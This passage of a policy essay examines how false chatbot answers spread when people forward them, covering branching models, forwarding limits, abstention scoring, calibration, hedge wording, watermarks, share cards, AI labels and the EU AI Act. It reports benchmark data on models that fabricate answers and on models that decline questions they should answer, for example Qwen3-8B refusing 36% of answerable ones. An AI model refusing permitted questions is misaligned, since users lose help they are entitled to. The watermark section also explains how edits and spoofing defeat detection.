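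Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, tested this kind of model on 7,736 chains of retweets about Ireland's same-sex marriage referendum and 39,547 chains of tweets with web links. R was 0.46 for the first set and 0.90 for the second. It stayed roughly constant from one round to the next, as the formula requires, except in the first round, which is a good reason to give m its own value. The data included only chains with at least one retweet, and the sampling of web links favoured popular ones, so 0.90 is probably too high for an ordinary link. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) also concludes that branching models suit the early stages of Twitter chains.

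Evidence from WhatsApp itself is rougher. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* gives the app's forward count for about 4.8 million donated messages from Indian groups. About 76% had a count of zero, 17% a count of one, and fewer than 4% a count above two. There were 0.22 messages with a count of two for every message with a count of one. The same ratio was 0.39 for counts of three to two and 0.49 for four to three, and the number of messages with counts of five or more implies a ratio of about 0.68 after that.

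These ratios are only a crude guide to R, partly because pasting resets the count. Their rise is what one would expect if messages differ in appeal, because the dull ones drop out early and leave the catchy ones behind. So a single R for all false answers is a simplification, and a small number of catchy ones will account for much of the total.

The same paper includes an estimate that is much higher than an R below 1, but it describes only successful rumours. It estimates that each group passed viral misinformation on to 3.7 other groups, over nearly five rounds, which would be enough to reach hundreds of groups. The researchers left out any message they saw in only one group. They estimated that they had about 2% of the groups in the area, so a message had to be unusually widespread to appear in two of them. A daughter's text about tablets is unlikely to spread that far.

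Some messages travel very far. Jackson and colleagues cite research on internet chain letters that had passed through more than a hundred people, and on a meme that Facebook users reposted over 470,000 times. The meme's wording changed in about 11% of reposts, which produced more than 100,000 versions. For such messages, R must have been at or above 1 for a while, so the formulas do not apply.

The effort of passing an answer on also matters. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) studied 98 of the largest chains on Facebook and found two opposing influences on their growth, the effort of taking part and the social cost of staying out. Forwarding a chatbot's answer takes almost no effort, but relatives are unlikely to think less of someone who doesn't forward it.

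This suggests that an R of 0.8 is high for a typical chatbot answer, especially one about a particular man's medicines. A claim that concerns everybody, such as a voting deadline or a food scare, could plausibly reach that. At an R of 0.2, the six first recipients lead to only 7.5 recipients in all, about five of them unwarned. Doubling q or halving fabrications would each cut the number unwarned to about 2.6, while cutting R by a quarter would leave 4.8. If most chains are this short, preserving the warning on the first pass helps far more than the worked example suggests, and slowing later forwards helps very little.

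### Simulations of forwarding limits

WhatsApp's forwarding limits are the clearest real attempt to lower R. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated the effect of these limits using data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They treated two groups as connected if the groups shared a member, and started a rumour with one randomly chosen user. At each step, users who had seen the rumour had some chance of sharing it with up to 5, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the limit being simulated.

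Lower limits slowed the rumour by about a factor of ten, but it still reached everyone. This was partly because users in the basic version of the model never lost interest, so anyone who hadn't shared the rumour yet might still do so later. In versions where the rumour expired, it still reached more than half of the users if it lasted 100 steps, and almost all of them if it lasted 150.

R in these simulations was, in effect, well above 1, because a single share could reach a group of up to 256 people. At that level, a limit slows the spread and gives fact-checkers more time, but it doesn't much reduce the final total. When R is below 1, a limit reduces the total as well. The simulated rumour was far more contagious than most real content, since nearly 80% of the images the researchers collected from these groups appeared only once.

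WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits reduced all forwarding by 25% worldwide, which suggests a modest effect. In the worked example, recipients make 24 onward passes in total. A 25% reduction would leave 18, which only requires R to fall from 0.8 to 0.75, rather than to 0.6 as in the table. About 21 people would still be unwarned, compared with 12 at an R of 0.6.

Highly forwarded messages fell 70% within about two weeks of the April 2020 limit, according to The Next Web (2020). About ten of the 30 people in the example get the answer after five or more forwards, so a 70% cut would spare about seven of them, provided that nobody got round the limit by pasting. At an R of 0.5, fewer than one person in the whole chain is that far from the asker, so the limit would make almost no difference.

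### What the model leaves out

The formulas count every recipient as a new person, but family and friends belong to overlapping groups. In Melo and colleagues' Indian data, two groups that each shared a member with a third were also likely to share one with each other. A family of 15 cannot include 30 different recipients, so a false answer reaches fewer people than the formulas give.

Overlap also means that some people get the same claim several times, which may make them more likely to believe it or pass it on. *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026) simulated election rumours on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, assuming that users start spreading a rumour once they have seen it often enough. Even when users needed ten exposures, nearly 14% of the network spread it. The simulation overstates the effect of repetition, since its users never forget an exposure. In a busy family chat, repetition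 could still make up for some of the reach lost to overlap.

The model also leaves out corrections. A relative who spots the mistake can send a correction, which then spreads with its own m and R. In the viral messages that Garimella and colleagues collected, group members almost never challenged false claims, so leaving out corrections may not distort the results much for groups. It could matter more in private conversations, where a son can ring his father and correct him.

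The model also gives every unwarned recipient the same weight. Most of the 27 people in the example probably take neither medicine, so the mistake can do harm through them only if they pass it on to someone who does. The people most at risk are often among the first to get the answer, because the asker thought it applied to them. This changes the ranking, because lowering R does nothing for people who get the answer straight from the asker. In that first round, doubling q cuts the number of unwarned recipients from 3.9 to 1.8, and halving fabrications cuts it to just under 2.

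The model starts with one asker, but a chatbot can give the same false answer to thousands. For ten days, Grok gave its list of nine states to anyone who asked the right question. Watts and colleagues report on a detergent campaign that had an R of only 0.04 but began with 960,954 people and gained another 40,679 through sharing. A hurricane appeal in the same paper had an R of 0.77, but it began with 7,064 people and gained 23,544. A false answer that people rarely share can therefore reach more people, if a chatbot gives it to a great many askers, than an often-shared one that it gives once. A company that corrects the answer prevents the chains that later askers would have started.

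## Safeguards inside the answer

When the daughter texts her father about his tablets, he gets only the words she copied or remembered from the chat. Any safeguard for him has to be in those words or stop the chatbot from giving the false answer at all. Companies can train a model to withhold answers it would probably get wrong, to express uncertainty in the text, and to word that uncertainty so that people are likely to repeat it.

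### When guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", and they propose a different scoring rule. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, answering earns on average

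p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper mistakenly gives two.) A model that is 60% sure two medicines are safe together would lose 0.6 points on average by saying they are, so it does better to abstain. At 80% it would gain 0.2 points on average, so it should answer.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Mistake costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Mistake costs 3 (t = 0.75) | Mistake costs 9 (t = 0.9) |
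|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine have no penalty for wrong answers, so answering always scores better than abstaining. The tenth could give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but its marking guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with a fabrication in it.

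Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the same penalties in the benchmarks that companies already compete on, because a company can ignore a separate test of hallucination. They also want the confidence threshold stated in each question. Otherwise a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty, and developers will argue about whether the hidden penalty was fair.

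The rule doesn't specify the threshold t. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and the user. A wrong answer about a painkiller can do much more harm than a wrong closing time for a museum, which wastes somebody's afternoon. A model trained to apply whatever threshold it is given could at least be told to use a high one for questions about medicines.

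### What current models withhold

One benchmark that penalises mistakes comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a set of hard factual questions in several fields, which models have to answer without searching. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%.

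Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, with a net score of 67. It answered 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered 9%. The table compares it with two earlier Claude models, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested on an older set of questions, and with two small open models from *KGHaluBench* (2026), a separate test of what models know about people, places and other things. Some figures are calculated from the published ones.

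| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (older questions) | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 (older questions) | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (KGHaluBench) | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B (KGHaluBench) | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 60% |

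The last column matters most to recipients, because people can forward only the answers a chatbot gives. Both sets of questions are meant to be difficult, so these error rates don't represent everyday use.

The two open models were equally knowledgeable, but Gemma gave nearly twice as many false answers because it hardly ever abstained. Of the two older Claude models, Fable 5.1 gave slightly more right answers and slightly more wrong ones than Fable 5, and their net scores were equal. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, Fable 5 would be ahead, so which model looks better depends on how bad one thinks a false answer is.

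Models can also abstain too often. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest "hallucination rate" on the current benchmark, 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so each model gave false answers to at most 4% of all questions. But no model had a net score above 67, so neither Gemini can have answered more than about 68% correctly. Each must therefore have declined, or only partly answered, at least 30% of the questions, compared with 9% for Fable 5.2. The third-lowest hallucination rate belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably answers few questions correctly and declines many. A low hallucination rate alone is a poor reason to ask a chatbot about medicines or to trust its answer.

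KGHaluBench found that GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, declined about half of its questions. Some of those refusals were presumably justified. *Know2Guess* (2026) distinguishes justified refusals from unjustified ones by including questions that a model should decline. The small open model Qwen3-8B declined all of these, but it also declined 36% of the questions it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered. So companies can reduce fabrications without losing a third of the useful answers, at least in small models.

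*KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a chatbot that declines to answer explains where to find reliable information. "I can't confirm this, but a pharmacist can check it against his other tablets" gives the daughter useful advice to pass on. A bare "I don't know" may send her to another chatbot that is more likely to guess.

### Searching and checking

A model can also search for the answer before replying. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they warn that it doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing clear. Search can't supply facts that the asker left out, such as the state of her father's kidneys. A model can misread what it finds, as Perplexity did with the real leukaemia papers it gave Joe Riley.

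Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. This would have caught the three different birthdays that DeepSeek gave for Kalai. It would probably have missed Grok's wrong list of nine states, since Grok kept giving users the same list.

Developers can also ask a model whether its own answer is true. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 336 trivia questions. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the model rated the right answer as more likely to be true 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These ratings are too weak to catch every fabrication, but they are useful, and ordinary users never see them.

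### Stating confidence accurately

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a 70% chance, 70% should be correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% of those right. Its calibration error is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0, or ten percentage points.

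To be useful, a chatbot's stated confidence must be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The 78% figure for GPT-4o measures the second property. A chatbot that gets one voting question in eight wrong and attaches "88% sure" to every answer is almost perfectly calibrated, but its users learn no more than they do from the notice at the bottom of the screen.

The wording must also be faithful, meaning it reflects the model's actual confidence. A model whose internal scores give an answer a 60% chance of being right should not write "definitely". Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The models' expressions of doubt and confidence tracked accuracy perfectly in some cases, but in others the wording was more confident when the answers were wrong.

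The simplest way to get a model to express its confidence is to ask for a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". According to Steyvers and colleagues, this tends to be less accurate than reading the probabilities inside the model. Ulmer and colleagues describe two ways of training a model to do better. One trains the model until the percentages it states match how often it is right. The other uses a separate model to predict whether an answer is right, then adjusts the answer's wording to match that prediction.

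Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. A standard tool is the Brier score, which penalizes a model by the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.30 when it states 100% confidence, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.21 at 70%. The average penalty is always lowest when stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Damani and others (2025) that goes beyond right-or-wrong rewards and trains models to reason about their own uncertainty.

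Even a chatbot with well-calibrated confidence has to express it to the user, and people disagree about what words of doubt mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which "possible" meant anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. Its meaning also depends on the subject. People thought "possible" deafness was likelier than "possible" insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Numbers are more precise, and listeners tend to prefer them, but they can make a model seem more precise than it is, and they sound odd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

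### How readers respond to hedges

Steyvers and colleagues tested how 301 Americans interpreted doubt in an AI's answers. Each participant saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects that most participants knew little about.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer in a pair higher about 59% to 60% of the time, while the models' internal scores were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The internal scores therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

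In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanation. For all three models, people trusted the answers less when the models expressed more doubt. This worked much better than the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment, although the two studies measured different things. But people also trusted longer explanations more, and the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If a fabricated answer opens with a hedge, a long explanation may therefore restore some of the trust that the hedge removed.

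The researchers then estimated what would happen if the hedges matched the models' internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout, and the models are now old. It is still good evidence that readers can use hedges that reflect a model's confidence.

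Matching hedges did not help people choose better answers, however. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which one is right. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also picked an answer themselves and agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

Unlike these participants, the father can ring the pharmacist. A hedge could help him a lot by prompting that call, even if he has no idea which medicines interact. An experiment that only lets people choose between four answers can't detect this benefit, so the failure to improve decisions is weak evidence about medical advice. The result does suggest that a hedge should come with a next step.

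### Wording that might survive a pass

These safeguards help the asker, who reads the whole answer. They help her father only if she keeps them when she passes the answer on. People remember a claim more readily than generic words of doubt, which all sound alike, so making the doubt more like a claim might help. The chatbot could put the doubt in the same sentence as the advice, give a specific reason instead of a generic "may", name a source, and offer a short version ready to send. This hypothesis comes from research on retelling, and parts of that research count against it.

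In the experiments by Graeber and colleagues, people retelling a claim dropped doubts expressed in the same sentences as the claim. They dropped specific reasons for distrust, such as poor sources, to a very similar degree. So neither putting the doubt in the same sentence nor making it specific is enough to preserve it.

Named sources do not look like a promising safeguard either. In the experiment with the article on diabetes, only about two in ten people could later name the publisher. Graeber and colleagues also mention a popular health tip from the 2000s that eating six small meals a day helps people lose weight. People who repeated it rarely said where it came from, although it probably came from a memorably weak source, either a 1967 diet book or a trial with seven participants.

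As described earlier, stating confidence as a percentage barely reduced the loss, even though about half of the retellings then mentioned reliability, up from about 30%. The percentages also increased how much could be lost in retelling, because people who heard the originals saw a bigger difference between good and bad forecasts, 44 points on a 100-point scale instead of 30.

Details about the subject, such as building permits, did survive. This suggests a narrower version of the hypothesis, that doubt survives if it is expressed as a fact about the medicines rather than as a comment on the speaker. The table shows how that might work when a model is unsure about the painkiller.

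| What the chatbot writes | What the father may get |
|---|---|
| "You can take both. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." | "You can take both" |
| "You may be able to take both." | "You can take both", or a "may" that he takes for politeness |
| "Ask the pharmacist before you take both, because some painkillers can harm the kidneys of people on blood-pressure tablets." | "Ask the pharmacist first", or "it might be bad for your kidneys" |

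The last wording is still safe when people shorten it. In the others, the dangerous part is the easiest to remember. The second row's politeness is also a problem. Ulmer and colleagues report that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher standing, including a parent, so a father used to his daughter's tact may read "you may be able to" as good manners. He is less likely to read a sentence about his kidneys that way.

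If she copies a ready-made message, she doesn't have to remember to include the warning. The message won't help if she phones him instead.

### An experiment to test the wording

Researchers could test this by giving askers the same answer in different wordings and tracking what reaches their relatives. They could independently vary whether the caveat is in the same sentence as the advice or at the end of the answer, whether it is generic or gives a reason specific to the subject, and whether the chatbot offers a short message to send. That would make eight groups, plus a ninth that gets no caveat.

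Half of the answers should be true and half false. The false ones should include more expressions of doubt, as they would from a reasonably calibrated model. Askers should be free to copy the answer, paraphrase it, phone someone about it or do nothing, which the retelling experiments did not allow. Some should pass the answer on at once and others a week later. For ethical reasons, the false answers would have to be harmless, perhaps about the history of a local building, and the researchers would have to correct them with everyone the answers reached.

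The main outcome is the share of recipients who know about the doubt. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 45%, the researchers would need about 375 passed-on answers on each side of a comparison. Each answer in the eight groups counts towards all three comparisons, so about 750 in total would be enough for the main results.

They should also measure how many people each recipient tells, whether recipients check the claim, and how well they distinguish true answers from false ones. If belief in the true answers falls as much as belief in the false ones, the wording has only made people more suspicious. If people drop the reason about the subject as often as they drop a plain "may", the hypothesis is wrong.

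### Answers for a parent or a group chat

People sometimes tell a chatbot that the answer is for someone else. Even if 40 people in a group will read it, the number of readers isn't in itself a reason to require more certainty before answering, because it increases the benefit of a right answer as well as the harm of a wrong one.

An answer that is probably right for one person may be less likely to be right for the members of a group, because their circumstances differ. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the two medicines are safe together for a man with healthy kidneys. If a quarter of the father's old colleagues have kidney trouble that makes the combination unsafe, the same answer is right for only about 68% of them. If the model needs to be at least 75% sure before it answers, it should answer the daughter but should not write an unconditional version for the group. It could state the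 condition ("only if your kidneys are healthy") or recommend that each person ask about their own case.

When a user asks a health question for their father, the chatbot should first ask for relevant facts, such as his other medicines, and then repeat them in the answer. If the answer reaches the father's brother, the phrase "for a man of 74 with healthy kidneys" would show the brother that the advice might not apply to him. The chatbot should also write out the next step in full, since the father can't ask it a follow-up question.

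The stated confidence should change only if the facts do. Ulmer and colleagues found that the conversation's context strongly influenced how models used words of doubt. In the mental-health audit described earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers to caregivers twice as often as to patients. A model trained on human writing might hedge more just because a parent is involved, and the extra hedging would add no information about the medicines.

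Most people who forward a chatbot's answer don't tell the chatbot that they plan to, so its ordinary answers also have to be suitable for forwarding.

### Objections to hedging

One objection to disclaimers is that people ignore warnings they see all the time. Sharma and colleagues risk this by wanting disclaimers in every medical answer, though they also want them to adapt to the seriousness of the case. Some models already did this with images. GPT-4 Turbo attached a disclaimer to 34% of mammograms overall and to 52% of those most suggestive of cancer. But a model can be right about a tumour and wrong about a rash, so a disclaimer based only on seriousness won't help readers judge which answer to doubt.

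Limited evidence suggests that exposure to doubt can make people more alert to it. Graeber and colleagues studied American cable news from 2010 to 2024, using newspaper coverage to judge how uncertain the economy was. Channels' economic reports tracked that uncertainty more closely when the previous day's news had contained more words of doubt than usual. The effect was small, and it was a day-to-day effect among journalists, so it can't show that people would still notice a hedge after seeing it on a thousand chatbot answers.

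Hedges also inevitably make some sound advice look doubtful. Suppose a model gives 80 answers, ten of them wrong, and hedges those in which its confidence is lowest. If its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as GPT-4o's did on the trivia questions, it could hedge six of the wrong answers but would also hedge 14 of the 70 right ones. Seven in ten of its hedged answers would be correct. Only four of the 60 answers without a hedge would be wrong, or one in 15, compared with one in eight of all 80. For medicines, that trade-off seems worthwhile if a hedge leads to a phone call, but not if it leads someone to stop taking a tablet he needs.

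Users can also delete the hedge, which they may do because they want a shorter message or feel that doubt makes them look foolish. But they have a selfish reason to keep it. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they were proved wrong, while people who had hedged kept more trust. A daughter who drops the hedge and writes "you can take both" will be blamed if her father falls ill.

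A ready-to-send message makes the caveat easier to keep than to delete, but it also makes the answer easier to forward. In the previous section's example, where each recipient passed the answer to 0.8 others on average, doubling the caveat's chance of surviving each pass cut the number of unwarned recipients from 27 to about 20. If the message also raised that average to 0.84, the gain would disappear. But in shorter chains, where each recipient passes the answer to only 0.2 others, forwarding could more than double before the message did more harm than good. An average of 0.2 is probably more realistic for an answer about one man's tablets.

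## Labels, watermarks, share functions and laws

The safeguards in the previous section work only if the daughter passes on the right words. Companies and governments have put more effort into marks that identify content as AI-made, such as a hidden pattern, a record in the file or a visible label.

Even if such a mark reached the father, he would learn only that a chatbot wrote "you can take both", not whether the answer was right. Chatbots got about seven in eight practical voting questions right, so a person who disbelieved every marked answer would be wrong much more often than one who believed them all. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) likewise states that its labels show where content came from, not how trustworthy it is.

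Knowing the origin is still useful, and the father probably couldn't work it out alone. Shulman and colleagues cite an online game in which about 2,000 people judged whether a human or an AI had made something. They were right about texts 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. A watermark biases the choice. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, explains the best-known method:

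1. Before each new token, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key.
2. It makes green tokens more likely and red ones less likely. It doesn't ban red tokens, because the word "the" will sometimes be red.
3. The model picks a token, and the software makes a new split for the next one.
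4. To check a text later, a detector with the same key works out the lists again and counts the green tokens.

If the two lists are the same size, about half of the tokens in a human's text should be green. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − n/2) / (½√n)

G is the number of green tokens and n is the total. In Puccetti's example, a watermarked paragraph about turtles has 72 green tokens out of 100, so z is 4.4. A version without the watermark has 51 out of 91, so z is 1.15. The detector reports a watermark when z is above 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 texts.

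Google's SynthID uses several lists in a knockout tournament. With three lists, the model draws eight candidate tokens, and the lists cut them to four, then two, then one. Puccetti concludes that neither approach noticeably harms the quality of the writing.

### Why family messages defeat it

The table applies the same formula to messages of different lengths.

| Message | Tokens | Share green | z | Detected? |
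|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can take both", if every token is green | 4 | 100% | 2.0 | No |
| A short answer | 25 | 72% | 2.2 | No |
| Puccetti's example | 100 | 72% | 4.4 | Yes |
| The same text, heavily edited | 100 | 61% | 2.2 | No |
| A long answer, equally heavily edited | 400 | 61% | 4.4 | Yes |

Four tokens have a one in 16 chance of all being green by accident, so they can't prove that a message is watermarked. Even a message with only green tokens would need more than 16 of them to pass this test.

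The edited examples assume that the changes scramble half of the colours. Changing fewer than half of the tokens can do this. Each split depends on the preceding tokens (four, in the version that the method's inventors recommend), so changing one token can scramble up to five colours.

Some newer methods do better. Puccetti describes one that can detect a watermark in as few as 35 tokens, even after half of them are randomly changed. But it depends heavily on how freely the model could choose its words. That is a problem for practical answers, because the model usually has no choice of words when it gives a drug's name, a dose or a date, so the watermark has nothing to bias.

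The code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, because watermarks in shorter text are too unreliable. Most messages between family members are shorter than that.

Translating an answer for a grandmother replaces nearly all its words. Researchers have designed watermarks to survive translation, and under the code, companies should make their marks withstand paraphrase and translation as far as technically feasible. Any watermark is lost if the daughter explains the answer over the phone in her own words.

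A watermark that survives editing can remain in text whose meaning someone has changed. Suppose a chatbot writes a long answer advising against the two medicines, and somebody changes "can't" to "can". A detector would still find the watermark and correctly report that AI wrote the text, although the AI had given the opposite advice. Puccetti calls such deliberate changes spoofing, and found no method that resists both spoofing and removal.

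A company could instead log its chatbot's answers and compare suspect texts with the log. Puccetti rates logging as slightly more resistant to edits in the text than watermarking, but a log of health answers also records what people are worried about. The code makes logging optional and requires companies that keep logs to limit how long they store the data.

A recipient who wants to check a message also needs access to a detector. The code generally requires companies to provide one for free, but lets them restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, until the technology improves. This restriction is sensible because an unreliable result could mislead the public, but it means the father may not be able to check even a long message himself.

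### Images and screenshots

Images can have two kinds of mark. One is provenance metadata, and the leading standard for it is C2PA, also known as Content Credentials. The AI tool records in the image file what made the image and when, then adds a digital signature that matches only that version of the image and record. Software can use the signature to detect changes to either, but people can still delete the record.

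WhatsApp and similar apps compress photos to save data, which typically discards the metadata as a side effect. Sending a picture as a document usually preserves the metadata, but few people send pictures to their family that way. The code therefore requires a second mark for images, a watermark in the pixels, which should survive compression, cropping and screenshots as far as is technically feasible.

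Neither mark helps with a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The phone made the picture, so the file has no signed record from the AI company and no AI watermark in its pixels. Any remaining watermark is in the choice of words. To find it, software would have to convert the picture into text, remove the button labels and the daughter's own messages, and run a text detector on the rest. One phone screen may not hold enough text for the detector to work.

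A chatbot app could show its name and a short caveat inside the frame of each answer, instead of at the bottom of the screen. Most screenshots would then include both, and people could read them without a detector.

### What a share card could keep

A share card is a picture or formatted message that the app makes when someone presses "share". For the painkiller answer, it could show the daughter's question, the facts she gave about her father, the answer, the chatbot's name, the date, the sources and advice to ask a pharmacist. It could also link to the chat.

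| What the father gets | Bare copied text | Share link | Share card with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he taps anything | Only the words she pasted | A web address, perhaps with a preview | The question, answer, sources and caveat |
| The facts behind the answer | Only those in the pasted words | On the linked page, if she shared the whole chat | On the card |
| If he forwards it | The same words | The same link | The whole card |
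| If the answer proves wrong | Nothing changes | The company or sender could update the page | The picture stays wrong, but the page could change |

A card's main advantage is that people can forward it whole. In the model described earlier, a caveat protected the most people when it almost always survived each pass. Few other safeguards could keep a caveat attached that reliably, and a card does so only if people forward it instead of retelling what it says.

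A company could also correct the linked page after people had shared it. If people had shared Grok's nine-state list as a link to a page on X, the company could have put the correct deadlines there for everyone who opened it later.

Companies already have most of what they need to make such a card. The code encourages them to record the AI system's name, the company's name and the time in a file's metadata, and to offer users a visible label. A card would show people the same details that software can read in the metadata.

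But a card with a company's logo may make a false answer more convincing because it looks more authoritative than a text message. It also reveals the question, and a daughter may not want her uncle to know what she asked about her father's kidneys. She should be able to edit out private details, although readers may need those details to tell whether the answer applies to them. And, as with a link, her father may read only the line she adds above it. The case for cards currently rests on reasoning rather than trials, but an experiment could compare them with copied text.

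### How people respond to AI labels

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false", and it did not depend on whether the headline was true or whether AI had written it.

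People were sceptical largely because they assumed AI had written the headline without human supervision. That assumption may be unfair to a newspaper that uses AI to polish its headlines, but it is correct for most chatbot answers.

Such a label makes people believe fewer answers without helping them tell true ones from false ones. Suppose the father would have believed all 80 labelled answers he receives, ten of which are wrong, and the label makes him reject a tenth of them. He now rejects seven correct answers and one false one. That is a good result only if the false answer was much more dangerous than the correct ones were useful, or if he checks answers instead of rejecting them.

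Labels can also have no effect on belief. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that AI had written the argument, told others that a human had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments shifted people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people found the arguments, or whether they wanted to share them. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, so disbelief does not explain the result.

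The two results may differ because readers can judge the reasons in an argument, but mostly have to take a headline on trust. "You can take both" is more like a headline, so a label might well make the father more doubtful. A long answer explaining how each medicine works is more like a policy argument and could persuade him despite the label.

Labelling some messages can also affect how people see the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) call this the "implied truth effect". They attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines, and participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a second experiment, the same pattern appeared in which headlines people would consider sharing. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, since a missing warning no longer suggested that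 a headline had passed a check.

Those warnings were about whether content was true, not whether AI had produced it. But if people get used to seeing AI labels on pictures and long texts, they may assume that an unlabelled message came from a knowledgeable person. The short answers that families send each other are the least likely to have a label.

### The EU's AI Act

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days earlier. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, so for many popular chatbots this duty was only days old in early December 2026.

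The law firm Paul Weiss notes that neither the code of practice nor the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are binding, but about 190 organisations had signed the code by 31 July. Companies that don't sign have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

The first rule in Article 50 requires companies to make sure that people who use a chatbot directly, like the daughter, know they are dealing with AI, so that they can judge how far to trust it. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that the rule does not cover people who get the AI's output from someone else, as her father did.

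He would have that right if an AI agent messaged him directly. Under the guidelines, agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If the daughter's personal agent looked up the two medicines and texted her father, it could not pose as her. This is the only situation where Article 50 clearly requires that someone in his position be told about the AI without having to check.

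A second rule requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The rule covers text, though the code exempts short passages. Summaries and substantial rewrites need a mark, but AI translations don't, because the guidelines treat translation as ordinary editing. The information in the mark must also reach people by the time they are first exposed to the content. For hidden marks, the guidelines interpret "first exposure" as the moment when somebody decides to check the content and opens a detector, so a father who trusts his daughter and doesn't check her message will never receive that information.

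The third rule requires visible labels on deepfakes and on some published text about matters of public interest, such as health or elections. It does not apply to text that a person has properly reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines do not count a message in a small, closed group on a messaging app as published. They also exempt people who use AI for purely personal purposes, even if they post the results on social media. Under these rules, a private person in Europe could have posted Grok's list on Instagram without a label.

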